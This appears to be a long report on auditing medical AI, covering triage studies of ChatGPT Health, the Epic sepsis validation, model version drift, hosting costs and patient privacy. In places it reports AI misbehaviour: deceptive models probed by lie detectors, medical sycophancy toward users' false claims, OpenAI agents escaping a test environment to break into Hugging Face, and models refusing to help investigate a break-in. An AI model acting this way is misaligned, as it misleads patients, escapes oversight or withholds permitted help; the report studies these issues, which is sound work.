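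The last task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internals, the auditors scored 0.90. They scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one layer of the model's internal activity, and 0.98 with that layer and all 3,000 transcripts. But even the best-equipped auditors averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had. White-box lie detection is therefore not much use yet to someone who doesn't know in advance how a medical model might mislead people.

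Weights also don't show what data a model was trained on, which is why EPFL published the data behind Fully Open Meditron. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite research showing that corrupted medical training data can go undetected by standard safety tests.

Auditing a model is also different from auditing a product built on it. ChatGPT combines a model with hidden instructions, web search, filters and, for some users, connected medical records. Someone who tests a downloaded model learns little about an app that adds all of these. An auditor who sees only a product's answers also can't test its filters separately from the model.

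### The Epic sepsis case

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a standard measure, the probability that it rates a patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than one who doesn't.

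In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the model's scores with patient outcomes across 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 67% of the sepsis cases and still raised an alert on 18% of all stays. It flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly.

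Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. That may explain some of the shortfall, but a hospital relying on Epic's figures would have expected it to perform much better.

The Michigan researchers needed the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, and their hospital had both because it was a customer. They did not need the weights, and they could not have found out how many cases the model missed from the weights without patient records.

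Repeating this for a consumer chatbot is harder because OpenAI holds the conversations, while hospitals hold most of the outcomes. If ChatGPT tells a patient to stay home and they arrive at a hospital by ambulance the next day, they may appear in both sets of records without anyone connecting them.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it through its ordinary web page. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 invented scenarios, each written once with symptoms alone and once with test results added. The researchers ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether the prompt included a misleading remark,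 such as a friend saying it was nothing serious.

The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the right answers using clinical guidelines.

ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to emergencies in which the patient should have gone to the emergency department. It also advised 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it did not underestimate the urgency in any of 128 responses.

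The 52% figure comes from 64 responses to only four vignettes, which covered an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The comparison by race also needed more data. The chatbot underestimated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the true difference could have been between 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour and 14 points against them. Access to the model's weights would not have narrowed that range, but testing more scenarios would have.

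One of the most worrying findings concerned the banner that ChatGPT Health is supposed to show, with a crisis line's number, when someone reports suicidal thoughts. It appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about such thoughts. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave symptoms alone, and in none of 16 when the prompt added normal laboratory results. Someone testing the model alone would have missed this, because the banner is part of the website. But the Mount Sinai team had access only to the website, so it could not find out why the banner failed.

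OpenAI welcomed the research but disputed what it showed. According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, a spokesperson objected that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and give more context rather than rely on one reply. The spokesperson added that few people had access so far and that OpenAI was still improving safety before a wider release. OpenAI also told Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, that it continuously updates the model.

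Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney tested part of this objection. They couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 vignettes to six leading models through APIs. They changed how the prompt described the case and how the model had to answer. On the four emergency vignettes, the results varied widely:

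| Description of the case | Form of answer | Responses scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Fixed choice, as in the Mount Sinai test | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

Two AI judges assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels. With the rewritten cases, every answer they scored as a failure had told the patient to be seen the same day, often adding when to go to the emergency department instead. The judges recorded these answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample also doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient.

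OpenAI therefore has a point that a single forced answer is a poor measure of its product. But forcing a choice doesn't always make models look worse. It produced the lowest failure rates in the table, but in an earlier experiment by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in 0 of 25 trials with a forced choice and in all 25 with free text. The 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would mislead someone in an emergency, and the Macquarie study doesn't provide a better one because it didn't test the product or a real conversation.

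AI tools may do no better in real conversations. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public discussed invented medical scenarios with AI tools. Participants identified the condition about a third of the time, and only 43% made the right decision about what to do next. One user who mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had" was told to go to the emergency room, while another who described the same scenario less vividly was told to take aspirin and stay home. OpenAI replied that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since addressed some of the concerns.

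The Mount Sinai results soon went out of date as well. The team had tested a version running on gpt-5-mini. When OpenAI opened the health feature to US users in July, it ran on GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026).

Another independent test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 out of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The result is encouraging, but the cases were different from Mount Sinai's, and with only 50 of them, ChatGPT-5.5's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

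### Studies that needed the weights

The Macquarie experiments showed that the answer format affects the result, but couldn't show where in the model this happens. The multiple-choice instructions may change how a model reads the case, or the model may read the case the same way and go wrong when it picks a letter. The first problem might require different medical training, while a developer could probably fix the second by changing the interface.

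*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of three small open-weight models (two versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B). It uses sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into thousands of separate features. Some features respond to recognisable things, such as medical symptoms.

The medical features became active while the models read the case, whichever form of answer the prompt requested. A simple classifier identified emergencies from the internal activity at that stage, scoring between 0.95 and 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But the medical features were inactive when the models chose a letter. In both Gemma models, features that responded mainly to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for more than 91% of the measured influence on the choice.

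This is good evidence that much of the trouble arises when the model selects its answer, and nobody could have obtained it through an ordinary API. However, the autoencoders did not capture about 14% of the activity in the Gemma models and 34% in Qwen, so they may have missed other differences. The models are also far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT. Even among these three, free text raised accuracy by 17 points in the smaller Gemma but lowered it by 10 in the larger one.

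Other researchers want weights mainly because the weights don't change. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) studied medical sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false claim. They put 500 medical questions to five open-weight models under 48 conditions and repeated each combination 10 times, for 1.2 million trials. The conditions varied who the user claimed to be, whether the user cited invented evidence, whether the false claim came before or after the model's first answer, and whether the model's instructions included the correct answer.

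Models' answers agreed with a user's false claim 7.0% of the time when the user made it after a correct answer, and 2.5% of the time when it came with the question. When the claim came after the answer, the odds of agreement were 2.6 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson. Invented evidence made agreement more likely when it came with the question but less likely when it came after the answer.

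Ping and colleagues say they used open-weight models because a hosted model might have changed halfway through an experiment of this size and wouldn't have shown its complete reasoning, which they wanted to analyse. They also wanted the kind of model that hospitals run themselves for privacy reasons.

Fixed weights also make it easier to settle disagreements between studies. SycEval, an earlier study, tested three closed models on questions from the same collection and found more sycophancy when the false claim came with the question. Ping and colleagues found the opposite. The models or the scoring might explain the difference. Anyone can rerun Ping and colleagues' experiment on the same five models, but rerunning SycEval on its original three may not be possible because developers retire hosted versions.

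### What 300 good answers prove

If a hospital tests a model on 300 varied cases and finds no dangerous answers, it can be about 95% confident only that the true rate of dangerous answers is below 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by *n* after *n* cases without a failure.

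A 1% rate would mean 10,000 dangerous answers for every million questions. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the hospital would need 3,000 cases without a failure. The cases would also have to resemble the ones its doctors will bring and be independent of each other. Running one case 16 times with small changes, as the Mount Sinai team did, gives much less information than running 16 different cases.

If the developer updates the model without telling anyone, the 1% limit applies only to the old version, and the new one might be better or worse. If the hospital repeats its test and the new version's true failure rate is 0.5%, the hospital will still see no failures about 22% of the time.

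Auditors can combine their results when they test the same downloaded weights, or a hosted snapshot that the developer promises not to change. If two hospitals each find no failures in 300 different cases, their results together reduce the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.5%.

### Permission to test and publish

Nobody needs Ant Group's permission to test LingSante or publish the results, since its licence allows almost any use. With a hosted model, the developer sets the terms. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for example, forbade users to bypass its safety measures, and trying to bypass them is the obvious way to test them. A company that dislikes such a test can close the researcher's account and, in principle, sue.

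*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against people who do safety research in good faith and follow reasonable rules for disclosing what they find. Developers would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, perhaps with universities or other independent bodies deciding who qualifies. Software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws. Deciding who is a genuine researcher would raise the same difficulties as vetting users of GPT-Rosalind.

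Some suppliers of electronic health records once had contracts that stopped hospitals from discussing problems with the software in public. In 2020 the US government barred developers of certified health software from restricting most communications about its safety, usability and security. A general chatbot isn't certified health software, so a hospital that wants the same freedom has to negotiate it, which is simplest before it signs the contract.

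Some researchers can't get an account. According to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, ChatGPT Health was not yet available in the European Union, Switzerland or the UK when the Mount Sinai study came out.

Developers sometimes invite outsiders to investigate, but set the terms themselves. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. If a patient died, an investigation on those terms would probably not satisfy the family.

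Pre-release testing is limited too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access still depends on the developer's discretion. Unlike academics and hospitals, some regulators can demand documents.

White-box audits don't require public weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or could work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Outside AI, financial auditors see confidential accounts under strict contracts, and more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Giving AI auditors secure access would weaken the argument that medicine needs open weights for auditing. So far, though, developers have rarely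 offered such access, and mostly to government institutes and a few specialist organisations.

The lawsuit over ChatGPT's medical advice may test how much an outsider can demand. CBINEWS reports that the plaintiff, a former pastor who says the chatbot persuaded him to delay treatment, wants the court to halt the health feature until an independent audit shows it is safe. OpenAI denies the allegations. If the court granted the request, someone would have to decide what the audit should include, because there is no settled standard for one.

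### Who can afford an audit

Asking a chatbot 960 questions costs little, but checking whether the answers are right is expensive. For the Mount Sinai study, three physicians independently judged every vignette, drawing on 85 guideline citations. Free-text answers take longer to check because a doctor has to read each one, and paying doctors to read 1.2 million of them would be too expensive.

Auditors therefore often use another language model to grade answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that did this. In the studies that compared AI judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. OpenAI's models were the most common judges. Many people want to audit OpenAI's products, and a judge may favour answers from related models.

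Ping and colleagues' study shows how useful an AI judge can be and where it can go wrong. A physician and one of the researchers marked 480 trials by hand, and the AI judge agreed closely with them, scoring 0.87 on the scale where EPFL's AI judge scored 0.23. But the judge was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was also one of the five models under test and had the lowest rate of sycophancy after a challenge. GPT-OSS-120B may really have been the most resistant model, but using a second judge from another company would have been an easy way to check.

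*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that auditors would miss serious errors if they tried to save doctors' time by having them read only the answers a model was unsure about. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

Patient data is unevenly spread as well. A large teaching hospital can compare a model's output with thousands of outcomes, as Michigan did, while a university computer science department usually has only public questions or invented cases. But the computer scientists are more likely to know how to examine a model's internals. The best audits will probably come from hospitals and computer scientists working together, though even then they may struggle to run the largest open models, such as LingSante.

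Developers could pay for audits, but an auditor who depends on them for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. A levy on developers, distributed by a public body, would partly avoid this conflict of interest. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries or computing power can sometimes make up for limited access, so a company that refuses to share its weights could at least give auditors free use of a fixed snapshot of the model. That might be nearly as good as the weights for studying whether the model treats Black and white patients equally, but it would not be enough for an auditor who suspects the company of tampering with the answers.

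## Dependence on a supplier and the cost of running one's own model

A hospital that has validated a hosted model still depends on the developer to keep that version available and unchanged. Holding the weights removes this dependence, but the hospital then has to pay for a server and staff to maintain it.

### How hosted models change

Developers often offer a model under an alias, a general name that they point at newer versions over time. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested whether language models take account of mutations that make a drug ineffective, and used undated aliases to query the hosted models. The researchers can't find out afterwards which versions answered, so anyone who repeats the study may be testing different models. They recommend using dated names in future work.

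A dated model name helps, but the developer can still change how it runs the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a start-up, changing only the founder's name and university. In September 2025 the model recommended investing €16,950 more in founders from elite universities than in the others. A year later, under the same dated name, the gap was €12,966. A third run five weeks after that gave almost the same result as the second, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test was about investing rather than medicine, but a hospital using GPT-4.1 would have had no more warning of the change than Facchini did.

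*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a much larger change. An effect that was strong across eight runs with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o in May measured exactly zero in all eight in June. The researchers consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. But a fault in their own software could also have produced the zeros, so this is weaker evidence than Facchini's.

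Developers acknowledge that such changes can happen. Facchini read the public policies of five developers and a hosting company. OpenAI warns that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that a fixed version will stay the same, but the promise doesn't cover safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. None of the public contracts guarantees a stable model, though a large hospital might be able to negotiate such a guarantee.

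Researchers can also lose the settings they relied on. Many studies, including *From Mutation to Medication*, set a model's "temperature" to zero to make its answers as repeatable as possible. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists that setting as removed from the API version dated 21 October 2026.

### Retirement dates

Developers usually announce a model's retirement in advance. The dates below come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Facchini and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

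| Developer | Stated notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones, about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months, ending 14 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days, ended 30 November 2026 |
| Google (Gemini API) | None for stable models | Gemini 4 Argon: 2 weeks, ending 15 December 2026 |
| Mistral | 6 months for most models | Mistral Large, November 2024 version: 3 months, ended 31 May 2026 |

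OpenAI gave GPT-5 customers the full six months but GPT-4.1 customers only three. Facchini points out that OpenAI published no reason for the shorter period, which its policy allows for safety or compliance. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, is more predictable in its government cloud, where it sets a model's retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead. But it reserves the right to retire a model at shorter notice if it finds a security or compliance problem.

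Providers also differ in how they handle requests to a model after its retirement. A request to a retired Claude model fails, so a hospital finds out at once. Google's Gemini API instead sends the request to a newer model. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best closed model on GlobMed-Bench, have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. From 15 December, requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which did so well on the difficult diagnoses in DxFiles, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon. This keeps the service running, but a hospital that missed the announcement could go on treating patients with the help of a model it has never tested. On Google Cloud, the company's platform for business customers, requests to a retired model typically returned an error as of May 2026, which is safer.

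OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January, which will affect both researchers and hospitals that depend on it. Researchers use it to grade answers in OpenAI's original HealthBench, so they will need another grader, and new scores won't be strictly comparable with old ones. A hospital that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's servers will lose its version the same day. It can't easily make a replacement there, because OpenAI is closing self-service fine-tuning to its remaining customers on 6 January. OpenAI sells some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models and hopes to offer them to the public again, but acknowledges that researchers lose access in the meantime.

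### Medical answers before and after

Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026), in *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, put 12 cases to three chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. ChatGPT changed its answer in four cases, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven. All three gave answers that matched the guidelines more often the second time, but some answers moved away from the guidelines. The researchers compared only one answer per case on each date, so randomness may explain some of the changes.

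ChatGPT also improved on questions for the UK medical licensing exam. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026), in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, found that the model labelled "GPT-4" answered 88.0% of 191 multiple-choice questions correctly in June 2023 and 93.7% in December 2024. They credit OpenAI's updates but admit they can't tell from outside what caused the improvement. The questions had been public throughout and the chatbot could browse the web, so it may have seen some of the answers.

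Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, compared successive versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on 600 questions from the Chinese licensing exam and reported stable performance. But the total score can stay the same while many individual answers change. If two versions each get 540 of the 600 questions right, as many as 60 answers could have gone from right to wrong and another 60 from wrong to right. A hospital that retests a model after an update should therefore compare the answers case by case.

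A new version can also introduce a fault that nobody was looking for. *IatroBench* (2026) measures what models leave out of clinical answers. In a small exploratory comparison, GPT-4o gave less clinical content to laypeople than to physicians, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave less to physicians because they returned some empty answers. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* describes another case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became so agreeable in the ChatGPT app, though not in the API, that it might have endorsed a patient's mistaken ideas about treatment.

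Holding the weights avoids these problems only if researchers record which versions they use. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a study of how outdated documents can mislead medical models, used exact versions of Llama and Qwen that anyone can identify and download again. But the study did not log which versions of MedGemma it used, and could list only those available on 8 August.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

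On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July. Anthropic had promised customers 60 days' notice, but it could not guarantee this against government intervention.

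Facchini's record of the interruption doesn't identify the customers, so we can't tell from it whether any hospital lost a tool. Few hospitals can have depended on the models, though. One of them, Fable 5, had probably been on sale for only three days by 12 June. Its earliest retirement date is 9 June 2027, and Anthropic seems to set that date one year after launch, which suggests that it launched on 9 June 2026. No hospital could have validated it properly in that time. A similar order against a model that health companies had been building on for a year would do far more damage.

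Fable 5 came back with the same weights and a new safety filter. A hospital that had managed to test it in those three days would have had to check whether the filter blocked legitimate clinical questions.

A hospital can prepare for such an order by validating a second model from another supplier. A local copy of an open-weight model would suffice, and even a weaker one might be good enough to draft letters for three weeks. Hospitals outside the United States have more reason to prepare, because export controls are meant to restrict foreign access.

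### Proposed limits on Chinese open models

Governments can also act against models that people have already downloaded. In July 2026 the US government was considering restrictions that could make open-weight models effectively illegal, according to CareChronicle's *Full AI Communism* (2026), an opinionated newsletter on AI in health care. Supporters of restrictions cited cyberattacks, other misuse and Chinese laboratories that train their models on the output of American ones. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, added that open-weight models discourage investment in AI infrastructure.

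David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused the closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM also backed open weights, while Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban. CareChronicle argues that a ban would prevent hospitals from continuing to run the model they had tested and approved. It also describes how Hugging Face used a local copy of the Chinese model GLM 5.2 to reconstruct a break-in after American models reportedly refused to help investigate it.

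The debate didn't stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and Ant published LingSante's four months later. If the United States did act, the effect on hospitals would depend on what the law covered. Under a ban on distribution, American hospitals could keep using their existing copies but might struggle to get newer versions. A ban on use would be much worse, because hospitals would switch the models off to comply with the law, even though the files would still work. Having the weights therefore makes a hospital less dependent on its supplier but doesn't protect it from a ban by its own government. An American hospital could replace a Chinese model with MedGemma 2, unless the law also covered American open-weight models.

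### What it takes to run a model

The smaller MedGemma 2 runs on a recent phone, and the larger one runs on a single 80-gigabyte card. LingSante-3.1-flash requires a much bigger hardware purchase. Its reference set-up is eight Nvidia H200 processors or four of the newer GB300s, according to Le Fil IA. Eight H200s have about 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, roughly twice what the weights need at one byte each. The spare memory holds the text of conversations in progress, which takes up more space when many doctors are asking about long patient records. A compressed version with about 4 bits per weight should reduce the weights to around 300 gigabytes.

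A hospital could instead run a model with about 124 billion parameters, the size of LingSante-3.1-air-VL. SGLang's *Ling 3.0 flash VL*, a guide to running a general model of about this size, specifies four H200 GPUs, or two with 8-bit weights. vLLM's *Ling 3.0 flash* describes a 4-bit version of a similar model that runs on one H200 or on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer. Many clinics could afford the desktop machine, but they would have to test how much accuracy the model loses when compressed.

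The hardware also needs software to run the model, such as SGLang or vLLM, and this software requires continuing attention. Ling-3.0-flash-VL needed a change to SGLang that SGLang's maintainers had not yet accepted, so early users had to install an unfinished version. vLLM's example uses a setting that lets code supplied with the model run on the user's machine. A hospital's security team should read that code before it is run, especially if the machine has access to patient records.

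Security updates make it harder to keep a tool unchanged. The weights stay the same, but an update to the program that runs them can slightly change the calculations, and so some of the answers. The hospital then has to repeat at least part of its validation, as it would after a developer's update. But it can choose when to update, compare the old and new versions, and go back if the new one does worse.

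### When a server pays for itself

The break-even point, in consultations per month, is the monthly cost of a server and its staff divided by the API cost of one consultation. Suppose a consultation uses 10,000 input tokens for notes, guidelines and questions, and 2,000 output tokens for the model's reasoning and answer. Gemini 4 Carbon costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Releasebot, so the consultation would cost 8 cents. With inclusionAI's Ling-3.0-flash-Sante, it would cost just over a tenth of a cent.

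In this example, the clinic has five doctors who each use its model 20 times a day, and the hospital has 3,000 clinicians who each use its model 10 times a day. Both have 21 working days a month. The clinic runs the larger MedGemma 2 on one 80-gigabyte card and pays a contractor for one day a month. The hospital runs LingSante on eight H200s and employs two engineers. The hardware and staff costs are assumptions, and real costs vary a lot between countries.

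| Per month | Small clinic | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 2,100 | 630,000 |
| Hardware and power | $350 | $15,000 |
| Staff | $800 | $30,000 |
| Total for its own model | $1,150 | $45,000 |
| API bill, Gemini 4 Carbon | $168 | $50,400 |
| Break-even against Gemini 4 Carbon | 14,375 consultations | 562,500 consultations |
| API bill, Ling-3.0-flash-Sante | About $2 | About $720 |
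| Break-even against Ling-3.0-flash-Sante | About 1 million consultations | About 39 million consultations |

The clinic would need almost seven times as many consultations to justify the cost of its own machine. The hospital would save about $5,000 a month compared with Gemini 4 Carbon if one server could handle the load, but a second server would eliminate the saving. Its clinicians would need about 1,700 tokens of output a second, averaged over ten-hour working days, and more at busy times.

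The result also depends on the supplier's prices. Until 30 November, Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon at an introductory half price. At that price, the hospital's bill would have been $25,200, well below the cost of its own server.

The models in the table aren't equally capable, so the cheapest may not be good enough. But the low price of Ling-3.0-flash-Sante suggests that renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is a sensible compromise. If the host drops the model, the hospital can take the same weights to another host or buy a server to run them on. Together AI, for example, removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service in May 2026, but customers could still get the weights and run them elsewhere.

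None of these figures includes validation, which could cost a clinic more than the tokens. If two doctors each spend ten minutes on each of 300 test cases, that takes 100 hours, or $15,000 at $150 an hour. Spread over a year, this is $1,250 a month, more than seven times the clinic's bill for Gemini 4 Carbon. If Google replaced the model after six months, the clinic would have to pay for another validation or use the new model untested. Clinics could share the cost of a validation, and if they used a model with fixed weights, they could also decide together when to repeat it.

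### Poorer health systems

A clinic in a poorer country may find it harder to get access to a hosted service than to pay for it. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* says that companies block some countries and may also refuse credit-card payments or limit what their APIs return. The paper doesn't measure how often clinics face these restrictions, and it acknowledges that open models have high set-up costs.

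A phone running MedGemma 2 offline avoids those barriers and keeps working when the internet connection fails. But the tuberculosis and outbreak tools that won prizes in Google's MedGemma competition have not yet been shown to benefit patients.

The better clinical evidence is for a hosted model. A study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment when clinicians used it. In HealMed, hosted models also did much better than open ones in Swahili and Zulu.

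But OpenAI limits free use of ChatGPT for Clinicians, and the free academic seats for GPT-Rosalind, to the United States. Extending a subsidy to poorer countries need not be very expensive. At 8 cents a consultation, a donor could pay for a thousand clinics of the size in the table for about $168,000 a month. It would make sense to give each clinic an offline model as well, in case the connection fails or a foreign government shuts off the hosted one.

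## Where patient data is exposed

A clinic that runs MedGemma 2 offline keeps its patients' records on its own phone or server, while a clinic that uses a hosted model sends its patients' records to a company. But Google trained MedGemma 2 partly on other people's de-identified health records, and anyone who downloads the model can search it for traces of those people.

| Arrangement | Patients whose records go into prompts | Patients whose records went into training |
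|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, trained without patient records | Their data reaches the vendor | None |
| Hosted model, trained on patient records | Their data reaches the vendor | Users may draw out information through the answers, but the developer can limit and log requests |
| Downloaded model, trained without patient records | Their data stays on site | None |
| Downloaded model, trained on patient records | Their data stays on site | Anyone with the weights can test them for as long as they like |
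| Downloaded model that a hospital fine-tunes on its own records | Their data stays on site | Staff, and anyone else who gets the tuned weights, may draw out information about the hospital's patients |

### What a vendor may do with records

Nahm and colleagues note that Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI offer business customers the business associate agreement required by HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law. The agreement lets the vendor process records on the hospital's behalf but forbids most uses that the hospital could not lawfully make itself. The vendor must also protect the data, report breaches, hold subcontractors to the same terms and, where feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends.

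A hospital should check whether its agreement also lets the vendor de-identify the records. One method HIPAA accepts is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and exact ages over 89. HIPAA doesn't protect what remains, so the vendor could train a model on it. Removing identifiers is harder with photographs. Nahm and colleagues point out that whole-body pictures may show a patient's recognisable features alongside a stigmatised condition. They cite a British teledermatology company that in 2021 disclosed patients' photographs without proper authorisation.

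HIPAA binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't cover what patients type into a consumer chatbot. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data held by consumer apps as well as hospitals, and it restricts transfers abroad. A hospital may send records to a vendor outside the EU if the European Commission has judged data protection in the vendor's country adequate. Otherwise the hospital and vendor usually sign standard clauses written by the Commission, and the hospital has to check that the laws of the vendor's country don't undermine them.

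The legal basis for transferring data from the EU to the United States has been unstable. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two transfer arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance law. The Commission approved a third in 2023, which opponents have also challenged in court. Using a data centre in Europe gives only limited protection if an American company runs it, because US authorities can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, raises a similar worry about Britain, where family doctors are legally accountable for their patients' records but the NHS increasingly relies on foreign technology that UK law can hardly reach. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own server avoids the transfer problem.

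### Leaks from hosted services

In July 2026 a simple Google search turned up a long list of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). The list included what looked like a real patient's medical report and clinical trial data with patients' names attached, according to *Claude’s private chats turned up on Google* (Mukherjee, 2026). Anthropic responded that users had made the chats public. Users had created these pages with Claude's sharing feature, many apparently assuming that only the recipient could see them. A year earlier, a search had found nearly 4,500 shared conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT conversations are showing up in Google search* (Dataconomy, 2025).

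In both cases, someone put identifiable patient data into a chatbot and then shared it. A contract can forbid this but can't prevent it. Neither case involved a break-in or shows that a vendor broke a contract with a hospital. A hospital can reduce the risk by buying a version that lets it switch off public links.

Patient records kept on site can still be stolen. In 2021, criminals shut down much of the Irish health service's computer network and stole patient data. But an attack on a vendor that serves many hospitals can expose far more records at once. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes insurance claims, exposed data on roughly 190 million people.

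### How a model memorises patients

Training rewards a model for predicting its training data well. The model can do this by learning general patterns, such as which drugs doctors prescribe for diabetes, or by memorising details of particular records. A memorised answer can look the same as sound medical judgement. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) give an example in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but if it suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain, it may be recalling a patient from its training data.

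Researchers have several ways to look for this:

- In a reconstruction test, they give the model the start of a patient's record and compare its continuation with what really happened.
- In a disclosure test, they leave out a sensitive diagnosis and see whether the model supplies it.
- In a membership test, they use the model's confidence to guess whether a record was in the training data. A model that has seen a record should be less surprised by its oddest events, so one common score averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens.
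- In a canary test, they add random labels to the training records and see whether the model can recall them. Medical knowledge can't help it guess a random label.

Except with canaries, a high score means little unless the model does worse on similar patients it never saw.

### Models trained on clinical text

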